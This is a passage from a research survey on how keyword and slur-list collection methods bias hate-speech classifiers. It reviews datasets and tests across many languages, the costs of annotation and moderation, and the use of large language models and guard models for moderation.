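The search found 500,000 tweets in Bengali script and 150,000 in Latin letters, which many Bengali speakers use online. Das and colleagues had annotators label 10,178 of them, about half in each script. The annotators labelled just over half normal, a third offensive and the rest hateful. The hateful tweets made up 16% of the labelled tweets in Bengali script (825) and 10% of those in Latin letters (510).

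One of the normal tweets says that Dalits, people whom the Hindu caste system places at the bottom, are questioning a citizenship law. A search for insults would have missed this tweet, and a classifier needs such examples to learn that people can mention Dalits without attacking them.

Adding names to a list can therefore reduce identity-term bias as well as cause it. In the invented example, a search for the minority's name would return all 10,000 mentions, and annotators would mark 98% of them harmless. The risk of bias is greatest when a builder skips the annotators and counts every match as abuse, or when the list includes the names of some groups but not others, because the omitted names still enter the data mainly in posts that also contain insults. Das and colleagues did not report how many of their tweets they found through names and how many through slurs, so the net effect on their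 data is unknown.

They also took no more than 75 tweets from any user, to avoid the kind of author bias found in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and no more than 500 from any month, so that a single event could not dominate. The monthly limit matters for group names, because a riot or an election can produce a burst of hostile posts about one community. With this limit, the tweets in Bengali script must cover at least eleven months. The limit per user is looser, since eleven people could in principle have written all 825 hateful tweets in that script.

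The annotators recorded which community each tweet was about, partly so that researchers could measure bias. Das and colleagues left that measurement to later work and warned against using their models on a platform without rigorous testing.

### Three slurs on Reddit

Slurs cause a different problem, because a search for them finds people quoting, discussing or reclaiming them as well as real attacks. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, counted these uses for three English slurs, which target gay men, Black people and transgender people. They found 2.6 million Reddit comments containing the slurs and selected 40,000, with no more than five per author. They deliberately included communities that support the targeted group, communities hostile to it and general ones such as r/funny.

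| Use of the slur | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 52% |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed, such as quoting or objecting to it | 16,729 | 42% |
| Another meaning of the word | 1,998 | 5% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1% |

Labelling every match as hateful would have been wrong for 48% of these comments. When a matched word had another meaning, it was nearly always the slur for transgender people, which is also short for a car's transmission.

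The share of slur uses that are not derogatory depends on where researchers look and which spelling they search for. Saleem (2021), in *Abusive Language Through the Lens of Online Communities*, found very few non-derogatory uses on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Only 0.16% of the Reddit comments with the n-word were reclaimed uses, probably because the search used the spelling that ends in "er". Davidson and colleagues found that the spelling that ends in "a" was common among Black Twitter users. Someone writing a seed list can therefore include or exclude thousands of friendly posts, depending on which spelling they choose.

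Kurrek and colleagues ran 100 comments of each kind through Perspective. Reclaimed uses and comments that discussed or quoted a slur scored as high as derogatory ones. A comment telling someone that a word was a slur and that they were ignorant for using it scored 0.95, and a person's account of a stranger calling them two slurs scored 0.89. The samples are small, and the researchers did not calculate a false positive rate. But when two kinds of comment receive the same range of scores, a moderator cannot separate them by changing the threshold.

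### Drag queens and queer slang

In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues used Perspective to score English tweets by well-known American drag queens, who use mock insults in their performances. Perspective rated some of their accounts as more toxic than those of white supremacists. The comparison is hard to interpret because an account's average score is not a false positive rate. White supremacists can also express hatred in polite words, which may have kept their scores low, so the result could reflect missed hate speech as much as wrongful flags.

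Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, measured how often classifiers wrongly flag queer slang. They collected 3,405 English sentences containing such slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, and kept only those that annotators considered harmless. A classifier that helps filter Dolma, a large text collection used to train language models, flagged 7.8% of the sentences. A version of HateBERT trained to recognise implicit hate flagged 31.2%.

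These are false positive rates, since all the sentences were harmless. They may be too low for queer slang in general, because the researchers left out 121 sentences that were apparently written by community members but might have been harmful, and those are presumably the hardest to judge. However, the researchers had no matching set of harmless sentences without queer slang. If HateBERT also flags 30% of ordinary Reddit comments, the slang isn't causing the errors.

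Sentences with reclaimed slurs had the highest scores, but some with "drag family" or "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) scored just as high, although neither phrase contains a slur. Many such terms come from Black and Latino drag communities, so this bias can affect the same people as dialect bias. Removing slurs from a seed list would not protect these speakers if the classifier also gives high scores to other features of their speech.

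### Harmless mentions of groups in ten languages

The evidence outside English comes mostly from functional tests. The English *HateCheck* includes reclaimed slurs, but Röttger and colleagues left them out of the multilingual version because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalents. The multilingual suite therefore cannot measure how often a classifier flags reclaimed slurs, though people do reclaim slurs in at least some of those languages. Some gay Italians, for instance, call themselves *fr\*cio*.

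It does measure errors on harmless mentions of groups. The table shows how often the classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets wrongly flagged neutral statements about a group, positive statements about one, and replies that quote hate speech in order to condemn it:

| Language | Neutral statements | Positive statements | Replies condemning quoted hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 56% | 52% | 90% |
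| Hindi | 51% | 60% | 83% |
| Portuguese | 43% | 33% | 78% |
| Dutch | 33% | 49% | 52% |
| French | 33% | 44% | 77% |
| German | 32% | 41% | 68% |
| Spanish | 31% | 29% | 60% |
| Mandarin | 20% | 24% | 56% |
| Italian | 16% | 19% | 62% |
| Polish | 11% | 26% | 39% |

Group names were a bigger problem than swearing in most of these languages. In German, the classifier flagged 9% of harmless swearing but 41% of positive statements about groups. In Spanish, it flagged 1% of the swearing and about 30% of the harmless mentions of groups. In Hindi, it flagged more than half of the kind statements about minorities.

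The classifiers did worst on replies to hate speech. These replies name the group and repeat the attack, so a program that gives little weight to the words around the quotation will count both as signs of hate. Members of the group are among the people most likely to write such replies.

As with swearing, the differences between languages come partly from how readily the classifier flagged anything, so a low rate of wrong flags in the table can accompany many missed attacks. The Polish version wrongly flagged few neutral statements but missed 32% of statements that openly expressed hatred of a group. The Portuguese version missed only 16% of those but wrongly flagged far more neutral statements. In Italian, the classifier did comparatively well on harmless mentions but missed 48% of attacks that used a slur.

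The groups with the worst scores also differed by language. Röttger and colleagues calculated an average F1 score for each group from hateful and harmless sentences that were identical except for the group named. In French, the score was 56 for gay people and 71 for women. The lowest score in Italian was for disabled people, and in Mandarin it was for Black people. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a separate set of tests for Hindi, also found that models treated some target communities differently from others. Balancing the data for the terms that caused errors in English could therefore miss the terms that cause errors in another language.

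### Tests in Southeast Asia

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extends the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used each country's laws to help decide which groups to cover, such as vulnerable workers in the Thai tests and people with HIV in the Vietnamese ones. Native speakers checked the sentences, and 13,579 passed. Like the earlier suite, *SEAHateCheck* has no test for reclaimed slurs.

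The researchers tested twelve language models, then trained nine of them further on existing collections of posts, many from Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. Before this training, the models did well on open threats and slurs but very badly on replies that quote or refer to hate speech to condemn it. Training raised scores on these replies in several languages, but many models still did worse than random guessing.

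Further training could also make errors on group names more common. When the training posts contained too few harmless mentions of a group, some models became more likely to flag neutral sentences about religion, gender or sexuality, as one would expect from the Wikipedia word counts. Training on a skewed dataset can therefore worsen a model that already handles group names reasonably well.

### Swapping group names in Dutch

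A builder can make new harmless examples, rather than search for them, by replacing the group named in existing posts and keeping each post's label. If "Moroccan" and "Belgian" appear in the same sentences with the same labels, neither name can help the classifier predict harm.

In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) tried this with a classifier that labels Dutch comments as appropriate, inappropriate, offensive or violent. They listed 85 terms for groups that matter in Dutch society, found 2,649 training comments that contained at least one, and swapped the terms in four ways. For two of these, they used a large language model, which either chose the new group freely or took it from the list. For the third, they tried every term and kept only sentences that a language model rated at least as likely as the original. For the fourth,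 they used a dictionary to replace each term only with one of the same kind, such as one nationality noun with another.

Swapping identity terms is harder in Dutch than in English because Dutch adjectives change their endings. The third method produced *jong* ("young") where the grammar requires *jonge*. Some swaps also produced nonsense. *Iemand zwart maken* (literally "to make someone black") means to ruin a person's reputation, but a language model changed it to "to make someone white". Another swap turned a sentence about coming out as a woman into one about coming out as old.

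Bauer and colleagues measured fairness by putting the 85 terms into 17 harmless and 17 toxic templates, such as "hug [term]" and "destroy [term]". The two fairness columns in the table show how much the verdict changed when the group changed. Zero means it never changed, and 0.36 means it changed in roughly 36% of comparisons. The last two columns come from the project's ordinary test comments.

| Training | Change in verdict, harmless templates | Change in verdict, toxic templates | Precision, offensive comments | Recall, offensive comments |
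|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.36 | 0.11 | 63% | 91% |
| Language model, free choice | 0.011 | 0.26 | 76% | 81% |
| Language model, fixed list | 0.001 | 0.32 | 76% | 80% |
| Likely sentences only | 0.001 | 0.20 | 77% | 81% |
| Dictionary | 0.003 | 0.28 | 79% | 80% |

Retraining almost eliminated the effect of the group's name in harmless sentences. The retrained versions also wrongly flagged fewer real comments, accepting 81% to 84% of the appropriate ones, compared with 72% for the original classifier.

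After retraining, the classifier treated groups less evenly on toxic sentences. Scores for religion rose from 0.02, which meant that it gave nearly the same verdict on an attack whichever religion was named, to between 0.20 and 0.25. Skin colour was the main exception and improved with all four methods. Bauer and colleagues found the overall result counterintuitive and suggested that unrealistic sentences had added noise.

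Part of the explanation may be simpler. The original classifier seems to have flagged almost any hostile sentence that named a group, so it treated attacks on different groups alike. The retrained versions flag less, and the attacks they miss may be spread unevenly across groups. The recall figures fit this explanation, since out of 100 offensive comments, the original classifier missed 9 and the retrained versions missed 19 or 20.

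A builder could also reduce wrongful flags by raising the original classifier's threshold, but that would lower recall too. Swapping seems to have worked slightly better, since the F1 score for offensive comments rose from 75 to 78 or 79. But unlike Dixon and colleagues, Bauer and colleagues had no control with the same amount of extra unswapped data, and they acknowledge that more training data may explain part of the improvement.

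They also reported two measures that compare whole categories of terms, such as nationality and religion. The largest gap between categories in the share of sentences flagged fell from 0.38 to between 0.06 and 0.18. The other measure, which compares error rates, fell from 0.53 to between 0.11 and 0.36. After retraining, the classifier caught attacks on some groups more reliably than attacks on others, but someone who saw only these figures would conclude that it had become fairer.

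### Annotators from the targeted groups

Adding and swapping examples both rely on the existing labels being correct. Those labels are often wrong for reclaimed slurs, so some researchers have recruited annotators from the communities concerned.

Kurrek and colleagues chose 20 annotators from 412 applicants to get a mix of sexualities, ethnicities and genders, and paired people who differed as much as possible. The pairs initially disagreed on 9% of the comments finally labelled derogatory, but on 68% of those finally labelled reclaimed. The researchers then relabelled 100 comments that had been labelled derogatory, all from a satirical forum for transgender people, this time with access to the writer's history and the rest of the thread. They changed 44 of the labels, so the annotators' varied backgrounds had not made up for the missing context.

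Veloso and colleagues found something similar when 33 volunteers, of varied sexualities and gender identities, checked part of their dataset. The volunteers agreed fairly well with the main annotator about whether a sentence was harmful, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.22 on whether the writer belonged to the group in question. Group membership often distinguishes a friendly use of a slur from an attack, so even a well-chosen annotator may have to guess when shown a single sentence.

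Telling annotators where a comment came from may help more. Saleem found that information about the online community reduced false positives for both language models and people. Similarly, annotators in the experiment by Sap and colleagues judged tweets less harshly after learning the author's dialect or likely race. Community information could also cause a model to miss real abuse inside a supportive community, so a builder would need to check recall there as well.

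Such context is easy to supply for Reddit comments, because each belongs to a named forum. A tweet found with a seed list usually has no such forum, so the builder would have to collect the surrounding conversation or the writer's earlier posts before annotation begins.

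## Collecting without a slur list, and testing on everyday posts

Classifier builders search for insults because harmful posts are rare, but there are other ways to find them. Researchers have searched for an ordinary word that often comes before an insult, read random posts, asked people to pass on harmful posts they came across, and paid people to write examples. Some of these methods cost little more than using a list. Researchers have also begun testing classifiers on random posts, where scores are far lower than on the usual test sets.

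### An Arabic word for addressing people

Arabic insults differ from country to country, so a list of them favours some dialects over others. Mubarak, Rashed and colleagues (2020), in *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter*, looked for a feature that all the dialects share. They noticed that many offensive tweets contain *yā*, roughly "O", which speakers put before a name or description to address someone. People often repeat it for emphasis, both in kind phrases ("O my mother, O kind one") and in insults ("O dog, O dirty one").

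In three random samples of 1,000 tweets each, only 1–2% were offensive, including pornographic advertisements. The share was 5% among tweets with one *yā* and 19% among tweets with at least two. Annotators who read only tweets with at least two therefore find an offensive one about every five tweets, instead of every 50 to 100.

Mubarak and colleagues collected 660,000 tweets with the repeated particle over three weeks in spring 2019. They listed the word sequences between the two particles, took the 10,000 most frequent and drew one random tweet for each, so no single insult could fill the dataset. A native speaker who knew several dialects labelled 1,915 of the 10,000 tweets offensive. Of these, 506 were hate speech, which in this project included attacks on supporters of a sports club.

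The harmless tweets are also useful for training. Some have the same form as an attack, and others contain an insult without being offensive, such as one that advises against calling a friend a pig.

People use *yā* to address someone, so searching for it favours direct insults. The most common attack in the data was calling a person an animal. A tweet demanding that refugees be sent home may address nobody and contain no *yā*. Mubarak and colleagues' description of the data as unbiased by topic, dialect or target is therefore too strong, though they acknowledged that the pattern may miss some styles of abuse.

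The dialects are also unevenly represented. Egyptian accounted for 36% of the offensive tweets, Gulf Arabic for 35% and the formal standard language for 15%, which leaves about 14% for Levantine and North African dialects together. The imbalance may reflect who uses Twitter, but the researchers did not give the dialect shares for all Arabic tweets.

Forms of address could work as search terms in other languages too. In Sinhala, two forms of "you" predicted offence better than the word for "bitch". The Greek data described in *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), an overview of a competition, came partly from searches for "you are", pejorative terms and the hashtags of television shows.

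### Random tweets in Turkish

Çöltekin (2020), in *A Corpus of Turkish Offensive Language on Social Media*, did not search for offensive posts. A search seemed unnecessary because a pilot had shown that more than 10% of random Turkish tweets were offensive.

Çöltekin used a list of frequent Turkish words to pick out Turkish tweets. *SOLID* (2020) describes a similar method for English, which involved searching Twitter for words such as "the" and "of", each chosen in proportion to its frequency in a large collection of books. Searches like these come close to random sampling because nearly everyone uses such words.

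Çöltekin drew 40,000 tweets at random from about 2 billion posted over 18 months. The sample excluded retweets, tweets with links, tweets of fewer than five words and tweets from verified accounts, which mostly belonged to companies and public offices. The final dataset has 35,284 tweets, of which 6,848 (19.4%) are offensive. These include 3,289 aimed at individuals and 1,743 (4.9% of the dataset) aimed at groups.

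Random sampling in Turkish produced the same share of offensive tweets as searching for the repeated particle did in Arabic. That share was about half the 42% in *SOLD* (2022), the Sinhala dataset that Ranasinghe and colleagues collected mostly by keyword.

Turkish tweets may not be ten times as offensive as Arabic ones, because removing links and official accounts raised the Turkish share and the definition of offensive was broad. One annotator marked a complaint about waking up with "a damn nausea" as offensive, and another marked a wish that small children had an off button. The 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues used a narrower definition and found that 0.50% of random Turkish tweets were hateful. An annotator would need to read about 20 random tweets to find one that Çöltekin counted as an attack on a group, but 200 to find one that the audit counted as hateful. Random sampling is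 therefore practical for offensive language in general, at least in Turkish, but much less so for hate speech.

Çöltekin's annotators were unpaid volunteers, all highly educated and recruited from personal contacts. Most tweets were labelled by only one person, although the annotators agreed on 92% of the 4,820 that two people labelled. The sample also reflected Twitter's biases. Even after an adjustment for population, most tweets came from the wealthier west and coast of Turkey, and few from the south-east, where many people speak Kurdish.

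### Posts that fact-checkers came across

In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) let 13 independent fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya choose the posts. The fact-checkers, who regularly saw abuse in their work, entered each example into an online form and labelled it. They supplied 20,297 passages between mid-2020 and the end of 2021.

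This method finds posts that a search for insults would miss. One Kenyan post says people were taught that "such horrible things can only be found in Luo Nyanza". It contains no slur, but a Kenyan reader would recognise an accusation against the Luo, an ethnic group who live in the Nyanza region. The fact-checkers in Brazil and Kenya also took passages from WhatsApp groups, which researchers cannot search from outside.

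The fact-checkers divided the passages into 13,031 that were derogatory, 4,901 that called for or implied excluding a group, and 2,365 that were dangerous because they could trigger harm. When colleagues relabelled some of the passages, they agreed on 63% overall but on only 19% of the dangerous ones. Agreement was much higher on which group a passage attacked. The project added a separate label for large ethnic groups because of a dispute in Kenya over whether the Kikuyu and Kalenjin, two large groups then in power, counted as minorities.

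The main drawback for someone building a classifier is that the data contains no harmless posts. Maronikolakis and colleagues could therefore train models only to sort harmful passages by how extreme they were or which group they attacked. When classifying passages by extremity, the models relied heavily on keywords and group names, including "Muslims", "luo" and "kikuyu". To train a classifier that separates harmful posts from harmless ones, a builder would have to add harmless posts that name the same groups. Otherwise the classifier would have the same identity-term bias as one built from a seed list.

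### Sentences written to fool a classifier

Annotators can also write examples to exploit the weaknesses of an existing classifier. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, used this approach to build GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 examples. They began with a classifier trained on existing German datasets. Annotators then tried to make it err in four rounds, and the researchers retrained it after each one:

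| Round | Source of the examples | Examples | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annotators' own sentences | 2,175 | 46% |
| 2 | Mostly machine-translated English sentences that fooled the classifier | 4,134 | 74% |
| 3 | News sentences that the classifier flagged | 3,227 | 1.5% |
| 4 | Mostly earlier examples, changed so that the correct label flips | 1,460 | 39% |

The third round finds false positives with few resources. The classifier flagged 8,056 of a million sentences from German newspapers, and nearly all the flagged sentences that annotators checked were harmless. Anyone building a classifier for a language with online news could do the same.

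Training on all four rounds reduced wrongful flags in the German functional tests. The share flagged fell from 64% to 6% for neutral statements about groups, from 76% to 23% for positive ones, and from 71% to 30% for replies that quote hate speech to condemn it. The classifier caught slightly fewer of some kinds of hateful statement, but its overall accuracy rose from 77% to 89%.

The classifier's errors depended on which rounds the added examples came from. When Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples from only the second round, three quarters of them hateful, the classifier wrongly flagged 96% of neutral statements about groups. When they added 800 from only the third round, nearly all harmless, it caught only 67% of direct threats, down from 94%. Adding a mixture of 800 from all four rounds avoided both extremes.

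People who write examples choose what to write about, so the dataset may not resemble what people post. *HateDay* tested classifiers on random German tweets, and the results are somewhat reassuring. The GAHD classifier scored 19%, about the same as Perspective, while four other public German classifiers scored between 2% and 9%. Those four models are probably smaller, however, so the new training data may not explain the whole difference.

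### Letting a classifier extend the search

A builder who has only a seed list can use it to start a broader search. For *NaijaHate*, Tonneau and colleagues trained a first classifier on 1,607 Nigerian tweets, most of them found with insults and the names of communities. They then used active learning, in which a classifier helps choose the posts that people label next:

1. The classifier scores 100 million unlabelled tweets.
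2. Annotators label 100 tweets drawn from the highest-scoring 10%.
3. The researchers add these labels to the training data and retrain the classifier.
4. They repeat the process 25 times.

This produced 2,405 usable tweets, 25% of them hateful, compared with 33% in the keyword sample. About 73% of the hateful tweets found with the classifier contained none of the original search words, which is much closer to the 94% in everyday Nigerian tweets.

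To test whether this helped, Tonneau and colleagues trained several models on equal numbers of tweets from each sample, with the same proportions of hateful, offensive and neutral ones. They tested both versions of each model on random tweets, and the version trained on the active-learning sample always did better. This is close to the experiment that earlier comparisons of sampling methods lacked, because the platform, definition and annotators were the same for both samples. The researchers used their random sample only for testing, so the experiment doesn't show how a classifier trained on random tweets would do. That sample also contained only 49 hateful tweets.

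A model pretrained on 2.2 billion unlabelled Nigerian tweets did comparatively well even with the keyword sample. Exposure to how people generally write may therefore make up for some of what a list misses.

### Scores on everyday tweets

Both *NaijaHate* and *HateDay* report average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks posts. The researchers start from the highest-scoring post, calculate the precision at each hateful post, and average the results. If the only two hateful posts rank first and fourth, average precision is 75%, the mean of 1/1 and 2/4.

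For the Nigerian test, Tonneau and colleagues labelled 30,000 random tweets. The best score was about 84% on held-out tweets from the training samples, 90% on tweets that various classifiers had given high scores, and 34% on the random tweets.

Much of that drop occurs because hateful posts are rarer among everyday tweets. A random ranking scores roughly the share of posts that are hateful, which is about 28% for the held-out tweets and 0.16% for everyday ones. The classifier scored about three times the random score on the held-out tweets and about 200 times on everyday ones. The lower score on everyday tweets is still the one that matters to moderators, because they have to find hate speech where it is rare.

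Tonneau and colleagues built *HateDay* from an archive of all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, about 375 million. They removed retweets and drew 20,000 random tweets in each of eight languages, plus 20,000 from each of four countries where English dominates on Twitter. Three annotators labelled every tweet. Averaged over the models, languages and countries, average precision was 87% on functional tests, 40% on existing datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Functional tests use short, clear sentences, which are a poor guide to real posts.

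The table compares Perspective with the public classifier that did best on existing datasets in each language other than English:

| Language | Public classifier, existing datasets | Public classifier, everyday tweets | Perspective, existing datasets | Perspective, everyday tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 26% | 6% | 19% | 10% |
| French | 36% | 16% | 40% | 38% |
| German | 64% | 19% | 54% | 19% |
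| Indonesian | 90% | 4% | 66% | 11% |
| Portuguese | 19% | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Spanish | 73% | 8% | 51% | 34% |
| Turkish | 32% | 2% | 31% | 7% |

A builder who relies on the usual test sets can therefore choose the wrong classifier. In Arabic, Indonesian and Spanish, the public classifier beat Perspective on existing datasets but lost to it on everyday tweets. Some public classifiers may have been trained on posts from those datasets, which would inflate their scores. On everyday tweets, Perspective did better even in Turkish, which its developers do not officially support.

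Perspective's advantage did not extend to random tweets from Nigeria, where it scored 9%, compared with 31% for a classifier trained on the *NaijaHate* data.

### What the classifiers wrongly flagged

The largest problem that Tonneau and colleagues identified was that classifiers mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. Among the 50 tweets in each sample that the best classifier rated most hateful, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the top of the ranking. Offensive tweets took more of these top places when they were more common relative to hateful ones.

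Some of the other false positives quoted hate speech, such as a tweet asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others differed from an attack by only a few letters, such as "emigration is a catastrophe", which would be hostile to newcomers if it said "immigration". Many were replies that annotators could not judge without seeing the conversation.

In the Nigerian test, a classifier trained on American posts gave very high scores to tweets containing *ya k\*ke*, which means "how are you" in Hausa. The second word looks the same as an American slur for Jews. A classifier trained on Nigerian tweets did not make this mistake.

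These results do not show how many of the errors came from seed lists. Builders had used keywords to collect many of the existing datasets, but neither project measured how wrongful flags varied with the collection method. Tonneau and colleagues did find that classifiers performed better where existing datasets covered the most frequently attacked groups, with a correlation of 0.76. Having more labelled data showed no clear benefit. The correlation rests on only 12 languages and countries, and average precision also tends to be higher where hate is more common, as it was in India. Still, the correlation suggests that a builder should find out who is being attacked before writing a list.

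### How many flagged posts a moderator must read

Because no threshold gave both good precision and good recall, both projects considered having people review what a classifier flags. Tonneau and colleagues calculated the share of all posts that moderators must read as:

*S* = recall × prevalence / precision

The number of flagged posts per hateful one is 1 divided by precision, which equals *S* / (recall × prevalence). In the Nigerian test, moderators who read the top-scoring 1% of tweets would see 60% of the hateful ones. With a prevalence of 0.163%, that is 0.01 / (0.60 × 0.00163), or about ten tweets for each hateful one. The other rows of the table use the same calculation:

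| Tweets | Share read | Hateful tweets found | Tweets read per hateful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, *NaijaHate* | 1% | 60% | 10 |
| Nigeria, *NaijaHate* | 10% | 76% | 81 |
| *HateDay*, average prevalence of 0.7% | 1% | 20–40% | 4–7 |
| *HateDay*, average prevalence of 0.7% | 10% | 70–90% | 16–20 |

The *HateDay* rows are approximate because they combine an average prevalence with the range of results for most languages and countries. Results for Turkish were worse, with only 40% of hateful tweets in the top 10%.

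Reading further down the classifier's ranking quickly becomes inefficient. In Nigeria, moderators who read the top 10% of tweets instead of the top 1% would find another 16% of all hateful tweets, but they would have to read about 345 tweets for each additional one. They would read about 610 to find one by picking tweets at random, so the ranking helps only a little in this range.

Whether this is practical depends on the size of the platform. The top 1% of Nigerian tweets came to about 9,200 a day in 2023, which a small team could read. The top 10% of English tweets on the day *HateDay* covers came to 5.1 million. These figures apply to public classifiers. Platforms may do better because they also have private models, user reports and information about who is posting.

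### What a hateful example costs

The three samples in *NaijaHate* allow an unusually direct cost comparison, because the project used the same definition and paid its annotators $12 an hour throughout. Three people labelled each tweet. If each of them read 100 tweets an hour, the rate that the 2026 audit assumes for moderators, the labelling costs would be:

| Method | Hateful share | Tweets per hateful one | Cost per hateful tweet |
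|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and community names | 33% | 3 | $1.10 |
| Active learning | 25% | 4 | $1.40 |
| Random sampling | 0.16% | 610 | $220 |

Active learning finds more varied hateful tweets than the keyword search and costs about 30% more for each one, not counting computing. Random sampling costs about 200 times as much per hateful tweet as the keyword search. Labeling enough random tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones for a training set would cost $220,000, so the project kept random tweets for testing.

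The other methods also take fairly little money or time. The fact-checkers received €1.50 per passage, which covered the time spent finding it but only one label. For GAHD, seven annotators worked 30 hours each, which comes to just under three minutes per hateful example. This excludes the time of the researchers and of two annotators who joined for the last round.

Methods that find hate speech with less labelling expose annotators to more concentrated abuse. At 100 tweets an hour, someone labelling the Nigerian keyword sample reads about 33 hateful tweets an hour, while someone labelling the random sample reads one every six hours. For GAHD, annotators also had to think up hate speech themselves. Labelling random samples is tedious. Each *HateDay* annotator labelled 20,000 tweets, which would take 200 hours at 100 tweets an hour. Pay ranged from $5 to $24 an hour, depending on country,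 education and experience.

### Too few attacks, but plenty of harmless posts

Even a large random sample contains few attacks on any one group. The 60% recall in the Nigerian test was measured on 49 hateful tweets, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Those tweets would average about eight for each of the project's six categories of target. The Kenyan sample in *HateDay* has only 31 hateful tweets. A builder who wants to know whether a classifier misses attacks on a small minority will need some kind of targeted search.

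Random samples are much better for measuring wrongful flags, because nearly every post in them is harmless. About 1% of Nigerian tweets are in Hausa, so a sample of 30,000 should contain roughly 300. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of these, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, which is small enough to reveal a large bias against Hausa speakers. Both projects focused on average precision instead, so they don't show which groups' harmless posts the classifiers flag most often.

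A random sample can also miss posts that a platform has already removed. Tonneau and colleagues therefore regard the Nigerian prevalence as a lower bound. Removals probably had little effect on *HateDay*, because the archive captured tweets ten minutes after people posted them.

### After free access to Twitter ended

In 2023, Twitter ended the free access that researchers had relied on, which made new random samples much harder to get. The Nigerian collection stops in July of that year. *HateDay* and the 2026 audit both use tweets from the same day in September 2022, so neither can show how slang or the targets of abuse have changed since. Methods that rely on people, such as those behind GAHD and the fact-checkers' collection, do not need this access.

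Some newer datasets use other platforms. Koch and colleagues used YouTube comments to compare keyword and random samples. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) reused Reddit comments from 2020 to 2023 in Arabic, Dutch, English, German, Spanish and Turkish. They took about 4.5 million comments on posts about 15 major events, such as the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, and divided them into short conversations. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to find hate speech, and kept the roughly 10% of conversations it flagged.

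Because annotators see the earlier comments in a conversation, they can judge replies that would be unclear on their own. The method also needs no list of insults, but it can miss toxic comments that the language model fails to flag. Schouten and colleagues assumed that the model would flag too much rather than too little, and so would keep most of the toxic comments, including those without insults. They did not report having people check the 90% that it discarded. The model also labelled the roughly 125,000 training comments, while native speakers labelled a test set of just under 3,000.

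The results are very uneven across languages. The selected conversations contain 92,139 comments in English but only 3,668 in Dutch and 2,106 in Arabic.

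## Whether large language models escape the problem, from 2023

A large language model can judge a post from written instructions, so a moderator no longer needs a purpose-built dataset or a seed list to collect one. That removes the most direct way for a list of insults to bias a classifier, but lists can still bias it indirectly. Developers have used word lists to filter the text that language models learn from, and they reuse datasets that earlier builders collected by keyword.

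### Prompted models and guard models

In the simplest setup, a moderator gives a general-purpose model a definition of hate speech and a post, and asks for a label and perhaps a reason. To change the rules, the moderator rewrites the definition instead of having thousands of posts relabelled.

Guard models are language models trained further to tell safe text from unsafe text. Many are meant to screen what people ask a chatbot, though they can also screen posts. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) shows how much their designs differ. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy along with the text and gives the probability that the text breaks it, so a user can edit the policy. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 assigns unsafe text to one of 14 categories, including hate. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives only yes-or-no answers, such as whether a request is harmful, so a moderator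 can't see which rule a post broke.

### Word filters on training text

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, which developers usually filter first. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three common methods: blocking web addresses, removing documents that contain listed words, and removing documents that a classifier rates as toxic.

The makers of C4, a large collection of English web pages, used the second method and removed every page that contained even one listed word. The list was originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). It includes "sex" as well as slurs for gay and Black people, so the filter would remove a sex education page or a discussion of a reclaimed slur along with abusive pages. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the list removes a disproportionate amount of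 African American English.

A model trained on few friendly uses of a slur may be worse at recognising them. These works examined what the filters remove, but did not test how the finished models judge posts.

Classifiers used to filter a language model's training data can also pass on the effects of a list. For *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, developers trained toxicity classifiers in nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. The Chinese classifier's training data included the sexism dataset, collected by keyword, that Jin and colleagues tested on later posts. Because the cut is fixed, it removes 5% of a language's documents whether 1% or 10% of them are toxic.

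### Reused and translated datasets

Developers also train language models further on existing collections of labelled posts. Ng and colleagues found that, in Southeast Asian languages, some models became more likely to flag neutral sentences about religion, gender or sexuality after this training. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that a model trained further on English data alone was worse at detecting hate speech in other languages than it had been without the extra training. It did especially badly on slurs, which differ from language to language.

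Guard models that cover many languages need labelled examples in all of them. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard 119, but the multilingual training data for such models is largely machine-translated from English, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Like a translated seed list, this data will lack local insults such as *aboki*.

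### Models as annotators and list writers

Some builders now have a language model label the training posts, as Schouten and colleagues did with about 125,000 Reddit comments. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) compares the biases of human and model annotators, using 135,556 labels that 8,472 people had given to English posts. The data included the annotators' age, religion, gender and other characteristics, and which group each post targeted. The researchers then had Solar, a small open model, label the posts again in the role of each annotator.

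The researchers counted how often each annotator group labeled posts about each target group more harshly than other people did, and how often more mildly. The intensity of a bias is the harsher count minus the milder count, divided by their sum. If teenagers were harsher on 10 posts about a religion and milder on 30, the intensity would be −20/40, or −0.5.

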